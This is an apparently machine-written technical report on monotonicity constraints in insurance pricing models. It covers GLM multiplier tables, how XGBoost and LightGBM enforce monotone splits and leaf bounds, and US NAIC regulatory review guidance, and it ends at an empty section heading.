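# Monotonicity Constraints in Machine-Learned Insurance Pricing: How They Are Enforced and What They Explain

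## How an insurance price is modelled, and what a monotone relationship is

A monotonicity constraint restricts a predictive model so that, as one chosen input increases, the prediction can move in only one direction. When insurers use such constraints in pricing, the input is a rating factor, which is a characteristic of the policy, person or property that affects the price, such as a driver's age or past claims. The prediction is the insurer's expected cost of claims. If a model is monotonically increasing in past claims, it can never give a driver with three claims a lower expected cost than an otherwise identical driver with two.

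Pricing tools are changing. The standard one is the generalized linear model (GLM), in which each factor multiplies the price by a published number. Gradient boosting machines (GBMs), which add up many small decision trees, and neural networks often predict claims better. But actuaries cannot read these models the way they read a GLM, and without restrictions the models sometimes produce prices that fall where everyone expects them to rise. This is one reason actuaries and regulators ask for monotone relationships.

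### From claims to a price

An insurer sets the price of a policy before it knows what the policy will cost. The usual method splits the unknown cost in two: claim frequency, the number of claims per year of cover, and claim severity, the average cost of a claim. Their product is the pure premium, the expected claim cost of a policy per year. Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, write it as

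$$\pi = \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{N}{e}\right) \times \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{L}{N} \,\middle|\, N>0\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of claims, $L$ the total loss and $e$ the exposure, meaning the fraction of a year for which the policy was in force. The formula assumes that frequency and severity are independent, which most insurers accept for convenience.

The pure premium covers only claims. The full premium is the sum of losses, the cost of handling them, underwriting expenses and underwriting profit, according to seminar slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018), the American professional body for property and casualty actuaries. Some of these costs are the same for every policy, and others grow with the premium. For example, a hypothetical insurer that spends 40 euros on each policy and needs 25% of every premium for commission and profit must charge (167 + 40) / 0.75 = 276 euros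 when the pure premium is 167 euros. The models discussed in this report estimate the pure premium.

A GLM for frequency or severity starts from a weighted sum of the factors and sets it equal to some transformation of the expected value, which statisticians call the link function. With a logarithm as the link, as Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, show, the sum turns into a product:

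$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu = e^{\beta_0} \times e^{\beta_1 x_1} \times \dots \times e^{\beta_p x_p}.$$

Each $e^{\beta x}$ is a multiplier that an insurer can print in a table. Henckaerts and colleagues publish the coefficients of such a model for 163,212 Belgian motor liability policyholders from 1997. The table below converts the coefficients for three of the model's factors into multipliers. One factor, the bonus-malus level, is a score that rises after claims and falls after claim-free years. The Belgian scale runs from 0 to 22.

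| Driver age | Multiplier | Bonus-malus level | Multiplier | Fuel | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.00 | Petrol | 1.00 |
| 26–28 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.15 | Diesel | 1.20 |
| 29–31 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.17 | | |
| 32–34 | 1.02 | 3–4 | 1.45 | | |
| 35–49 | 1.00 | 5–6 | 1.38 | | |
| 50–53 | 0.90 | 7–8 | 1.62 | | |
| 54–57 | 0.95 | 9–10 | 1.68 | | |
| 58–61 | 0.79 | 11–22 | 2.12 | | |
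| 62–72 | 0.78 | | | | |
| 73–95 | 0.81 | | | | |

The base frequency is 0.112 claims a year. This is the frequency for a driver aged 47 with a petrol car, a bonus-malus level of 0 and every other factor at its base level. For a driver aged 22 with a diesel car and a level of 12, the frequency is 0.112 × 1.38 × 1.20 × 2.12, or about 0.39. The companion severity model does not use fuel or bonus-malus. Its base claim costs about 1,495 euros, and its multiplier for drivers under 25 is 1.14. The pure premiums come to 167 euros for the older driver and 665 for the younger. Much of the GLM's appeal is that anyone with the tables and a calculator can repeat this calculation. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, a paper from 2026, gives transparency and ease of governance as the reasons GLMs remain attractive in practice.

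A GLM is not automatically monotone. In the table, the multiplier drops from 1.45 at levels 3–4 to 1.38 at levels 5–6, so a driver whose record worsened would pay slightly less. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. An actuary who notices it can merge the two bands or overwrite one of the multipliers. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet*, call this kind of repair trivial for a GLM because the modeller can change the coefficients directly.

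### What GBMs and neural networks put in place of the table

A GBM starts from one constant prediction for every policy. At each iteration, the algorithm calculates for each policy which way and how strongly a small change in the prediction would reduce the error. It then fits a small decision tree to those corrections. The tree sorts policies into groups by yes-or-no splits, such as whether the bonus-malus level is above 6. Every policy in a group gets the same correction, scaled down (to 1% of its size in the Belgian study) so that no single tree has much influence. The frequency models of Henckaerts and colleagues contain between 1,400 and 2,700 such trees, each three to five splits deep. As one factor varies, the prediction therefore changes in steps, with a step at every cut-off that any tree uses. The basic algorithm does not require neighbouring steps to go in the same direction. Whether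 a step goes up or down depends on the claims on either side of it, and deep in a tree those claims may be few.

In a neural network, the factors pass through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and bends the result, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. The last layer's weighted sum then goes through an exponential. Without the layers in between, this would be the log-link GLM above. Richman and Wüthrich use layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, which have some 1,500 weights, not counting those that encode categories such as vehicle brand. Driver age feeds into all 32 units of the first layer, with positive weights in some and negative in others, and each unit bends at a different age, so the modelled price can rise, fall and rise again as age increases. Training adjusts the weights only to match the observed claims, so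 the curve also follows the noise in them, and a second training run from other random starting weights gives a somewhat different curve. Richman and Wüthrich note that it is hard to explain to a customer why her rate went up one year and down the next.

Insurers accept this because GBMs are more accurate. On the Belgian data, the GBM had the lowest Poisson deviance, a measure of the misfit between predicted and actual claim counts, on all six held-out portions of the portfolio. In *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a GBM's deviance on a French motor portfolio was about 3% lower than that of the best GLM.

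Since such a model has no table, the analyst has to probe it. An individual curve, also called an individual conditional expectation or ICE curve, takes one policy, varies one factor over its range and records the prediction at each value while everything else about the policy stays as it was. For policy $i$ and factor $\ell$ it is

$$\tilde f_{\ell,i}(x_\ell) = f(x_\ell, \boldsymbol{x}^*_i),$$

where $\boldsymbol{x}^*_i$ holds the policy's other characteristics. A partial dependence plot is the average of these curves over many policies. The average can mislead. Suppose that for one policy the predicted frequency rises from 0.10 to 0.14 as a factor increases, and for another it falls from 0.12 to 0.08. The partial dependence plot is then flat at 0.11, as if the factor did nothing. Henckaerts and colleagues came across a less extreme case. They drew bonus-malus curves for 1,000 policyholders,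 using a single regression tree fitted to the Belgian claims. The average rose with the bonus-malus level, but for certain policyholders the curve went down, so that a worse claim history would have earned them a lower premium.

### Monotone, with the other inputs held fixed

The formal definition applies to any chosen set of factors. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, split the inputs into the factors that should be monotone, $\boldsymbol{x}_\alpha$, and all the rest, $\boldsymbol{x}_{\neg\alpha}$. The model $f$ is monotone (increasing) in the first set when raising those factors never lowers the prediction:

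$$\boldsymbol{x}_\alpha \le \boldsymbol{x}'_\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(\boldsymbol{x}'_\alpha, \boldsymbol{x}_{\neg\alpha}) \ge f(\boldsymbol{x}_\alpha, \boldsymbol{x}_{\neg\alpha}),$$

for every value of $\boldsymbol{x}_{\neg\alpha}$. The inequality between the two vectors means that no entry of the first exceeds the matching entry of the second. For a decreasing relationship, the modeller flips the sign of the factor. If $f$ is smooth enough to have derivatives, the condition amounts to checking that the derivative with respect to each chosen factor is nowhere negative. The staircase of a GBM has no useful derivative, so there the check has to compare predictions.

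The words "for every value" mean that every individual curve must rise or stay level, including curves for combinations of characteristics that no customer has yet had. If all of them do, so does their average, which a partial dependence plot shows. But a rising partial dependence plot does not guarantee that every individual curve rises or stays level. Plotting a thousand individual curves can reveal a violation but cannot prove that none exists.

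The same symbol, $\boldsymbol{x}_{\neg\alpha}$, appears on both sides of the inequality, which formally expresses "other inputs held fixed". The definition compares a policy with a copy of itself that differs only in the chosen factors, not with another real customer's policy. In the Belgian table, a petrol driver aged 25 at bonus-malus level 2 has a combined multiplier of 1.62, while one aged 60 at level 5 has 1.09. The driver with the worse score pays less, but this does not violate a monotonicity constraint on the bonus-malus level, because the two also differ in age. The constraint also does not guarantee how one customer's price changes from year to year, since at renewal the driver and the car are both a year older and the bonus-malus level has probably changed.

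Monotonicity in each factor also does not determine which of two factors has the larger effect. A model may be monotone in recent claims and in older claims and still charge more for an old claim than for a recent one. Chen and Ye treat the comparison between factors as a separate requirement, pairwise monotonicity. The weak version applies only when the two factors start from equal values. For example, if a borrower has missed as many payments in the last two years as before then, another recent missed payment should raise the predicted risk of default at least as much as another older one. The strong version applies whatever the starting values. In Chen and Ye's criminal justice example, an additional felony should always weigh at least as much as an additional misdemeanour.

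For some rating factors, the direction of the effect is hardly in dispute. A worse bonus-malus score or more past claims should mean a higher expected claim frequency, and a higher sum insured should mean a higher average cost per claim. A higher deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder bears, should lower what the insurer expects to pay.

Driver age, by contrast, does not have a monotone relationship with claim frequency in the Belgian data. Frequency is high for the youngest drivers, falls until about 35 and levels off, then starts to fall again around 50 and turns upward around 70. Actuaries usually want the price to vary smoothly with age, without jumping about from one birthday to the next.

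### Direction, size and the whole calculation

If a price never falls as past claims rise, we know the direction of the effect but not its size. A model that ignores past claims satisfies this constraint, as does one that triples the price after a single claim. In a GLM, the size of an effect is a number in the table. In a GBM, it may differ from policy to policy. Henckaerts and colleagues found that the effect of a car's power on claim frequency was steepest for young drivers and weaker for older ones. An analyst can still measure the effect for each policy from its individual curve.

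The 665 euros above came from a handful of multiplications, whereas a GBM calculates a price using all of its roughly 2,000 trees. Henckaerts and colleagues remark that an insurer that must file its pricing model on paper could print every tree, but that this would be neither practical nor insightful for the regulator. From here on, an opaque model is one whose calculation is too complex for a person to follow directly from inputs to price, even if that person knows the direction and size of each effect.

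A pricing model can be easy to follow or monotone without being both. The Belgian GLM is easy to follow but has a dip in its bonus-malus multipliers, while a GBM can be monotone in every factor and still be opaque. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, also list transparency of each factor's own effect, transparency of interactions and monotonicity as separate requirements for a pricing model. They treat the two kinds of transparency as part of interpretability, and monotonicity as a practical requirement that helps actuaries justify the results.

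### The French motor data

Much of the evidence on constrained pricing models comes from one public dataset of French motor third-party liability policies, freMTPL2freq, available through the R package CASdatasets. For each policy, it records the number of claims within one accounting year, the exposure and nine characteristics of the driver, car and location. Five of these have a natural order: bonus-malus level, population density, driver age, vehicle age and vehicle power. Richman and Wüthrich, who test a constrained neural network on the data, expect claim frequency to rise with bonus-malus level, density and power, and set no direction for driver age or vehicle age. The dataset remains a standard test dataset. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) uses it to compare a GBM with a neural network.

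Richman and Wüthrich corrected errors in the file and then split it nine to one. Later work reuses this split.

| | Policies | Exposure (policy-years) | Claims | Claims per 100 policy-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 610,206 | 322,392 | 23,737 | 7.36 |
| Test | 67,801 | 35,967 | 2,644 | 7.35 |

*Enhanced Gradient Boosting for Zero-Inflated Insurance Claims* (2023) counts 34,060 policies with at least one claim among the 678,013 in the uncorrected file, which is more than the 26,381 claims left after the corrections in the two rows above. Error scores from papers that used different versions of the file are therefore not comparable.

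Claims are rare in either version, which explains much of the wiggling. At 7.4 claims per 100 policy-years, a group of drivers with 1,000 policy-years between them should produce 74 claims. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for counts, chance alone typically moves that number by about nine in either direction, or 12%. The lines in Richman and Wüthrich's plots of the raw frequencies are erratic as a result, most of all at values of each factor with little exposure.

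## Why actuaries and regulators ask for monotone relationships

Actuaries ask for monotone relationships mainly because claims are rare. In the French motor data, a group of drivers with 1,000 policy-years in total should have 74 claims, give or take nine. Suppose a second group of the same size is one step worse on the bonus-malus scale and truly 10% riskier, so it should have about 81. The riskier group will still have fewer claims than the safer one about 26% of the time, by chance alone. Across five such groups, each 10% riskier than the one before, an average of about one of the four steps will show this kind of reversal. A flexible model that fits the claims closely reproduces some of these reversals. Reducing the chance of a reversal to 3% would take about 10,000 policy-years per group, and the whole French training set would fill only 32 groups of that size.

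A monotonicity constraint removes a reversal by averaging. If the safer group happened to have 80 claims and the riskier one 75, the best fit that never decreases gives both groups 77.5. This is still wrong because the riskier group should pay more, but both figures are closer to the truth than the raw counts.

Noise also moves prices from one year to the next. The number of claims from an unchanged group of 1,000 policy-years typically differs by about 12, or 16%, between two years. A real model's prices move less than that because the model learns each factor's effect from many groups at once. Still, a customer whose circumstances have not changed may get a new price only because the insurer refitted its model, which Richman and Wüthrich found hard to explain to customers. Monotonicity solves only part of this problem, since it does not tie one year's model to the next, but it does rule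 out the case that is hardest to defend, in which a customer learns that she would have paid less with one more claim on her record.

The direction of some effects is known without claims data. If a repair costs 900 euros, the insurer pays 700 when the deductible is 200 euros and 400 when it is 500. Raising the deductible on a given policy therefore cannot raise the insurer's cost. Claims data may still show higher costs at higher deductibles, for example because underwriters accept risky customers only if they take a high deductible. Unless some other input identifies those customers, the model will attribute their extra claims to the deductible, and more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake. A monotonicity constraint adds the correct direction, which the claims cannot supply, but not the size of the effect. A constrained model fitted to such data would probably show no effect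 of the deductible, when a higher deductible should lower the price.

### The legal standard for rates

In the United States, the states regulate insurance prices. Their rating laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, according to the draft *Model Review Manual* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025), through which state regulators coordinate their work. Roughly, a rate is excessive if it is unreasonably high for the cover, inadequate if it is too low to pay the expected claims and expenses, and unfairly discriminatory if differences in price do not correspond to differences in expected cost. Some states must approve a rate before the insurer uses it, while others require only a filing, or none.

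This general standard does not specify the direction in which any factor must work, but a reversal can still become a legal problem. If noise alone makes a driver with three claims pay less than an otherwise identical driver with two, the price difference does not correspond to a difference in cost. The same problem arises when a constraint holds a price up or down against good evidence. The NAIC tells reviewers that some states may regard measures that soften premium changes as unfairly discriminatory when they substantially weaken the link between premium and expected cost. A regulator could raise a similar objection to a badly chosen monotonicity constraint.

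The NAIC's full membership adopted its guidance on reviewing models, the white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, in April 2021. It lists the information a reviewer may want when an insurer files a personal car or home insurance rating plan based on a GLM. The NAIC later added appendices for other types of model. None of this guidance is law, and according to the white paper, it cannot change the legal standards for approving rates and each state decides how to use it.

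### What reviewers ask about a tree-based model

The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) covers random forests and GBMs. Like the other appendices, it sorts its questions into four levels of importance. Reviewers need Level 1 information to begin a review, and insurers should ideally include it in their first submission. Reviewers need Level 2 information to continue reviewing all but the most basic models. They ask for Level 3 information only if a concern remains after Levels 1 and 2, and for Level 4 information if that concern is serious, for instance that the rates may be unfairly discriminatory. Every insurer that files a GBM should therefore expect the Level 1 questions, but many will never have to answer one at Level 4.

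Under item B.3.d, which is at Level 1, the insurer provides at least one plot for every variable in the model, showing how the predicted frequency, severity or cost changes with it, and gives a rational explanation for the relationship. The plot can be a partial dependence plot, an accumulated local effects plot, which adds up the changes in the prediction over small intervals of the variable, or a plot of Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs that produced it. The NAIC warns reviewers that partial dependence assumes the variable is independent of the others. The average can therefore include impossible policies, such as an 18-year-old with twenty claim-free years.

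Possible causes may be relevant to the explanation, but according to the appendix, "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". If the insurer has no rational explanation, "greater scrutiny may be appropriate". The reviewer should pay particular attention to unfamiliar variables and try to understand how they relate to losses.

Item C.2.a, at Level 2, concerns the insurer's filed rating plan, which may differ from the model behind it. The insurer describes how each rating variable relates to the risk of loss, including the customer behaviour that would make the risk differ. The plots should then be "consistent with the expected direction of the relationship". This is the closest thing to a monotonicity requirement in the tree appendix.

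The check in C.2.a is much weaker than the formal definition. Reviewers compare the expected direction with a plot, and a partial dependence plot shows an average over policies. In the regression tree of Henckaerts and colleagues, the average rose with the bonus-malus level while some policyholders' curves fell, so the tree could pass this check. A curve that rises overall but has a small dip might also pass, since the item does not define "consistent". An insurer that trains its GBM with a hard constraint goes beyond C.2.a, because the guarantee covers every individual curve.

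However, a monotonicity constraint does not satisfy B.3.d. In the white paper's example, an insurer uses data on murder or theft to predict wind damage, and reviewers should ask for a rational explanation. A modeller could easily force predicted wind damage to rise with the local murder rate, but the insurer would still have no explanation for the relationship. Conversely, the curve for driver age falls and later rises, so no single direction is right, but the insurer can explain both parts by inexperience and ageing.

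Several other items matter to an insurer that uses constraints:

- Under B.2.k, at Level 2, the insurer describes every setting that the modeller chose before training, and what a higher or lower value would do. A monotonicity constraint is normally such a setting, so the insurer should list it there, although the NAIC does not mention it as an example.
- Under C.7.b, at Level 3, reviewers ask whether a small change in one characteristic causes a large change in premium. A monotone model can fail here, since the constraint does not limit the size of a jump.
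- Under C.7.d, at Level 2, the insurer shows how renewal premiums will change and gives enough information to explain the changes to individual customers.

### Direction in the other appendices

The tree appendix, the NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024) and its *Appendix B-GAM* (2023) all include items on direction or shape, as the table shows. The first two never use the word "monotone" or "monotonic", and neither do the items on fitted curves in *Appendix B-GAM*. *Appendix B-RGLM* covers regularized GLMs, whose fitting procedure penalises large coefficients, which usually pulls the multipliers towards 1. *Appendix B-GAM* covers generalized additive models (GAMs), in which smooth curves replace some of the GLM's coefficients.

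| Type of model | Rational explanation for each variable | Direction or shape of the fitted effect |
|---|---|---|
| GLM (2020) | B.3.d, Level 3 | C.2.a, Level 2 |
| Random forest or GBM (2022) | B.3.d, Level 1, with a plot | C.2.a, Level 2 |
| GAM (2023) | B.3.e, Level 3 | B.4.c, Level 1; C.2.a, Level 2 |
| Regularized GLM (2024) | B.3.d, Level 3 | B.2.g, Level 2, for one method only; C.2.a, Level 2 |

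The explanation is a Level 3 item for a GLM, which reviewers request only when something else has worried them, but a Level 1 item for a GBM. This is probably because a GLM's coefficients already show the direction of each effect, which a reviewer cannot see in 2,000 trees. The wording also differs. For the three other types of model, the insurer explains why an increase in a variable should raise or lower losses, while for trees it explains the relationship it observed, whatever its shape.

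The GAM appendix gives the most guidance on the shape of curves. Under B.4.c, the reviewer should assess whether each plot has "an intuitive shape" and whether the curve extends sensibly into regions with little data. The reviewer also checks whether a horizontal line fits inside the confidence band around the curve. If it does, the variable may not be measuring any real difference in risk. A monotonicity check would miss this, since a flat curve is monotone. *Non-GLM Model Documentation* (Kloese, Yu and Perez, 2024), a presentation by three NAIC modelling specialists, advises reviewers to ask whether the shape matches the rational explanation, and to spend less effort on the mathematical functions that make up the curve.

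Item B.2.g for regularized GLMs comes closest to describing the problem. It mentions the derivative lasso, which penalises differences between the coefficients of neighbouring levels, so that levels merge when the data do not clearly separate them. For this method, the NAIC suggests that reviewers check coefficient plots to see whether levels have merged enough to "remove reversals between adjacent variable levels". The drop from 1.45 to 1.38 in the Belgian bonus-malus multipliers is such a reversal. A larger penalty makes reversals less common but does not rule them out.

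The appendices for GLMs, GAMs and regularized GLMs, but not the one for trees, also include an item, C.6.b, on cases where the model and the raw data disagree on direction. In the NAIC's example, if the multiplier for some attribute is 1.5 in one state's raw data and 1.25 in the model, the difference is plausible because the model adjusts for other factors. If it is 0.7 in the raw data and 1.25 in the model, the reviewer may ask whether people with that attribute tend to be low-risk in other ways. The NAIC is less concerned about borderline reversals. The item is at Level 4, but it shows that a direction that looks obvious in the raw data may not be the right one to impose on a model that holds other inputs fixed.

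### From guidance to checklists

The manual sets out how NAIC staff apply this guidance when a state asks for help reviewing a rate model, and it includes checklists of documents that the insurer should supply first. Staff do not recommend that a state accept or reject a model, and they do not test whether a variable correlates with an unlawful characteristic. The June 2025 draft left the month of adoption blank.

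The checklist for tree-based models goes slightly further than the appendix, under which the insurer comments on the plots for "variables of concern". In the checklist, the NAIC treats as essential a plot for every variable, with comments on why the relationships are reasonable, and a rational explanation of why each variable would plausibly affect risk. Monotonicity does not appear in the checklists for trees, penalized regression or neural networks.

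The neural network checklist fits pricing models badly. The insurer has to provide Shapley plots for each variable and explain what drives the ten worst scores. But much of the rest covers images, such as photographs of roofs, and how often the network misclassifies them. The checklist contains no request for a rational explanation of each variable or for the direction of its effect. An insurer filing a monotone neural network for claim frequency would find little guidance in it on how to present the constraint.

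Insurers objected to the amount of detail, and their letters are among the task force papers that open with the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025). The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body, called the checklists "overly prescriptive" and wanted insurers to choose how to show that a model is valid. It also complained that the section on neural networks treated them as if they only sorted things into categories.

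### Does "intuitive" have a legal basis?

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade body with nearly 1,500 member companies, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raise a more basic objection, that "intuitiveness" has no basis in law. If the statute requires only that prices correspond to expected costs, a variable that reliably predicts costs should meet that requirement, even if nobody can explain why it works. In its 2025 letter on the manual, NAMIC similarly urged reviewers to rely on actuarial standards of practice and each state's own statutes.

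The white paper gives this argument some support. Besides disclaiming any effect on the law, it lists topics that the NAIC had not covered and might take up later. One is guidance for regulators who want a causal or rational explanation for a variable and for why its effect has the expected direction. So the NAIC asked for such explanations in 2020 before it had worked out what a good one looks like.

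The best reply is that an explanation is evidence of whether a price meets the statutory standard. Insurers can search through many candidate variables, and some will appear to predict losses by chance. The NAIC's example is a company that tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong. If none of the 1,000 variables had a real effect, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one reached 0.001. A variable that predicted past losses only by chance will not predict next year's claims, so prices based on it will not correspond to expected costs.

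Good overall accuracy does not rule this out. In a simple demonstration, three NAIC specialists, including Kloese, added 100 columns of random numbers to a dataset.

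## Constraints inside boosted trees

An insurer that files a GBM has to show that the model's predictions move in a sensible direction. It can set that direction before training. The main boosting libraries accept a list with one entry per rating factor: 1 if the prediction must never fall as the factor increases, −1 if it must never rise, and 0 for no constraint. The training algorithm then grows trees almost as usual, but rejects some splits and limits the values of some groups.

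### How a tree grows

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper that introduced the library of the same name, write the model's score for policy $i$ as a sum of $K$ trees:

$$F(\boldsymbol{x}_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(\boldsymbol{x}_i).$$

The groups into which a tree sorts policies are its leaves, and $f_k$ returns the value of the policy's leaf. For each new tree, the algorithm needs two numbers per policy: $g_i$, the first derivative of the error with respect to the current score, and $h_i$, the second derivative. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of these numbers over all the policies in a leaf. The best value for the leaf is

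$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that pulls the value towards zero.

For claim counts with a Poisson error and a log link, the second derivative $h_i$ is the number of claims the current model expects from the policy, and the first derivative $g_i$ is that number minus the actual claims. If $\lambda$ is zero, the leaf value is therefore actual minus expected claims, divided by expected claims. If the model expected 100 claims from a group and 110 occurred, the value is 0.10. Adding 0.10 to the score multiplies the predicted frequency by $e^{0.10}$, or 1.105, before the algorithm scales the correction down.

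To decide where to split a group, the algorithm calculates how much each candidate split would reduce the error. Let $S = G^2/(H+\lambda)$ for any set of policies. The reduction is then

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_L + S_R - S_{\text{whole}}\right) - \gamma.$$

$L$ and $R$ are the left and right sides of the split, "whole" is the group before the split, and $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf. The algorithm chooses the split with the largest gain, then repeats the procedure in each of the two new groups. It is greedy, meaning that it never undoes a split that later turns out badly.

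Suppose a group has 200 expected claims and 240 actual ones. A split on the bonus-malus level puts 100 expected claims on each side. Drivers with better scores had 110 actual claims, and those with worse scores had 130. The leaf values are 0.10 and 0.30, respectively. With both penalties at zero, the gain is ½ × (1 + 9 − 8) = 1.

### Rejecting splits and bounding leaves

The first part of the constraint applies to candidate splits on a constrained factor. If the two values are in the wrong order, the algorithm must not use the split as it stands. In XGBoost 3.0.4 this rule takes a few lines of code. The Linux distribution Debian publishes the version for SYCL, a standard for programming graphics chips and other processors, in *split_evaluator.h*. That code gives a split in the wrong order a gain of minus infinity, so it loses to any other candidate.

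If the better scores had produced 130 claims and the worse scores 110, the algorithm would reject the split. The drivers would stay in one leaf with a value of 40/200, or 0.20, unless some other split separated them. Rejecting a split therefore has nearly the same effect as averaging the two sides.

Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost averages explicitly in one case, according to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of its documentation. The case is a tree whose leaves hold several outputs at once, such as separate frequencies for injury and property damage. For any output in the wrong order, both sides get the common value

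$$w_L = w_R = -\frac{G_L + G_R}{H_L + H_R + 2\lambda},$$

subject to the bounds described below and leaving out a second, optional penalty. The term $2\lambda$ appears because the penalty applies to both leaves. Averaging probably makes more sense than rejection here, since one output in the wrong order would otherwise block a split that improves the others.

Rejecting wrongly ordered splits does not by itself make a tree monotone. The original split, with 0.10 for better scores and 0.30 for worse ones, is in the right order. If the algorithm then splits both sides on vehicle age, which has no constraint, there is no order to check.

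| Bonus-malus | Vehicle | Expected claims | Actual claims | Value without bound | Value with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | New | 50 | 63 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Better | Older | 50 | 47 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Worse | New | 50 | 61 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Worse | Older | 50 | 69 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Without a bound, the tree assigns 0.26 to the owner of a new vehicle with a better bonus-malus score and 0.22 to one with a worse score. A worse claim history therefore lowers the price, even though every split on bonus-malus is in the right order.

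The second part of the constraint prevents this. When the algorithm accepts a split on a constrained factor, it takes the midpoint of the two values, here (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. Every later leaf on the better side must have a value of at most 0.20, and every later leaf on the worse side at least 0.20. The proposed 0.26 is too high, so the algorithm lowers it to 0.20. The 0.22 on the worse side already satisfies its bound.

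The XGBoost code also uses the shortened value to calculate a split's gain. For the vehicle-age split on the better side, the gain falls from 1.28 to 1.19. XGBoost would now choose a different split with a gain between those two numbers, so the bounds affect the tree's shape as well as its leaf values.

This is enough to ensure that a worse bonus-malus level never lowers a tree's prediction. Two policies that differ only in bonus-malus level can be separated only by a split on that factor. If no split separates them, they end in the same leaf and get the same value. If one does, the policy with the better level goes to the side where no leaf exceeds the midpoint of the two child values, and the other goes to the side where no leaf is below it. Later splits can only tighten these bounds, because the algorithm takes each new midpoint from values that already lie within them. The argument doesn't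 depend on the claims data, so the constraint is a hard one that holds even for combinations of characteristics that no customer has had.

### From one tree to the whole model

The step from one tree to thousands is simple addition. If $\boldsymbol{x}'$ is the copy with the worse level, then $f_k(\boldsymbol{x}) \le f_k(\boldsymbol{x}')$ for every tree. Adding these inequalities gives $F(\boldsymbol{x}) \le F(\boldsymbol{x}')$, and scaling each tree down by the same positive factor does not change the direction. With a log link, the predicted frequency is $e^{F}$. The exponential function is increasing, so

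$$F(\boldsymbol{x}) \le F(\boldsymbol{x}') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{F(\boldsymbol{x})} \le e^{F(\boldsymbol{x}')}.$$

The same holds for a severity model with a log link.

Constraining every tree is stricter than a monotone model requires, since a sum can be monotone even if some of its terms are not. Suppose the early trees overstate the difference between two bonus-malus levels. An unconstrained later tree could correct this by giving the worse level a lower value than the better one. A constrained tree cannot, so the score difference between two policies that differ only in bonus-malus level can only stay the same or grow as the algorithm adds trees. Scaling each tree down reduces this problem because no single tree can overshoot by much.

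### Looser bounds

The midpoint is a safe bound, but often tighter than necessary. In the example, the algorithm cut 0.26 to 0.20 even though the lowest leaf on the worse side was 0.22. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) criticised LightGBM, another widely used boosting library, for over-constraining its trees in this way, and proposed two alternatives, both of which LightGBM now offers. LightGBM's *Parameters* documentation lists the midpoint method as "basic" and the alternatives as "intermediate" and "advanced".

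The intermediate method bounds each side by the value on the other side instead of the midpoint. The first upper bound for the better scores would be 0.30. Whenever the tree grows on one side, the algorithm checks the leaves on the other side and tightens their bounds if needed. The result depends on the order of the splits. If the worse side splits first, into 0.22 and 0.38, the bound for the better side drops to 0.22, and new vehicles with better scores get 0.22. If the better side splits first, those vehicles keep 0.26, and the algorithm raises the value for new vehicles with worse scores from 0.22 to 0.26. The best monotone fit would give both groups 0.24, the average of the two proposed values.

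The intermediate method keeps a single upper and a single lower bound per leaf. In the advanced method, the bounds can differ between parts of a leaf, depending on which leaves on the other side each part borders. Auguste and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small dataset in which the prediction must rise from left to right. The first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The second divides the right side into an upper half at 0.5 and a lower half at 0.8. The third must assign a value to some points in the lower left whose true value is 0.7.

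- The basic method allows at most 0.45, the midpoint of 0.3 and 0.6.
- The intermediate method allows 0.5, the lowest value anywhere on the right.
- The advanced method compares the points only with the lower right, where the value is 0.8, so they can have their true value of 0.7.

All three methods produce monotone trees, but they differ in speed and in how much of the pattern in the data they preserve. According to LightGBM's documentation, the basic method does not slow training, the intermediate method slows it very little, and the advanced method may slow it down. Auguste and colleagues estimate that the advanced method takes about twice the usual time in the extreme worst case. The basic method is the default, so an insurer that sets only the directions of the constraints gets the tightest bounds.

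Auguste and colleagues also address a problem with greedy growth. A constrained split near the top of a tree imposes bounds on nearly every leaf below it, but its gain does not reflect how those bounds limit later splits. They therefore multiply the gain of constrained splits by a number below 1 near the top of the tree. At depth $d$, counting the first split as depth 0, and with a penalty setting $c$ of 1 or more, the multiplier is $1 - 2^{\,c-1-d}$, or zero if that is negative. With $c = 2$, it is 0 for the first two levels, 0.5 for the third and 0.75 for the fourth. Insurers should choose $c$ carefully because some of the Belgian frequency models use trees only three splits deep, where $c = 3$ would almost always exclude the bonus-malus level.

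Auguste and colleagues found a modest improvement when they tested the methods on 48,842 US census records. The models predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, with predictions constrained to increase with age, years of education and hours worked. The best combination reduced the error by up to 1% compared with the basic method early in training, and by about 0.1% at the point where the error was lowest. The intermediate method with the penalty did almost as well as the advanced method. On held-out data, some performance measures were worse than the basic method's after many trees, because looser bounds also make it easier to fit noise.

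### How the libraries differ

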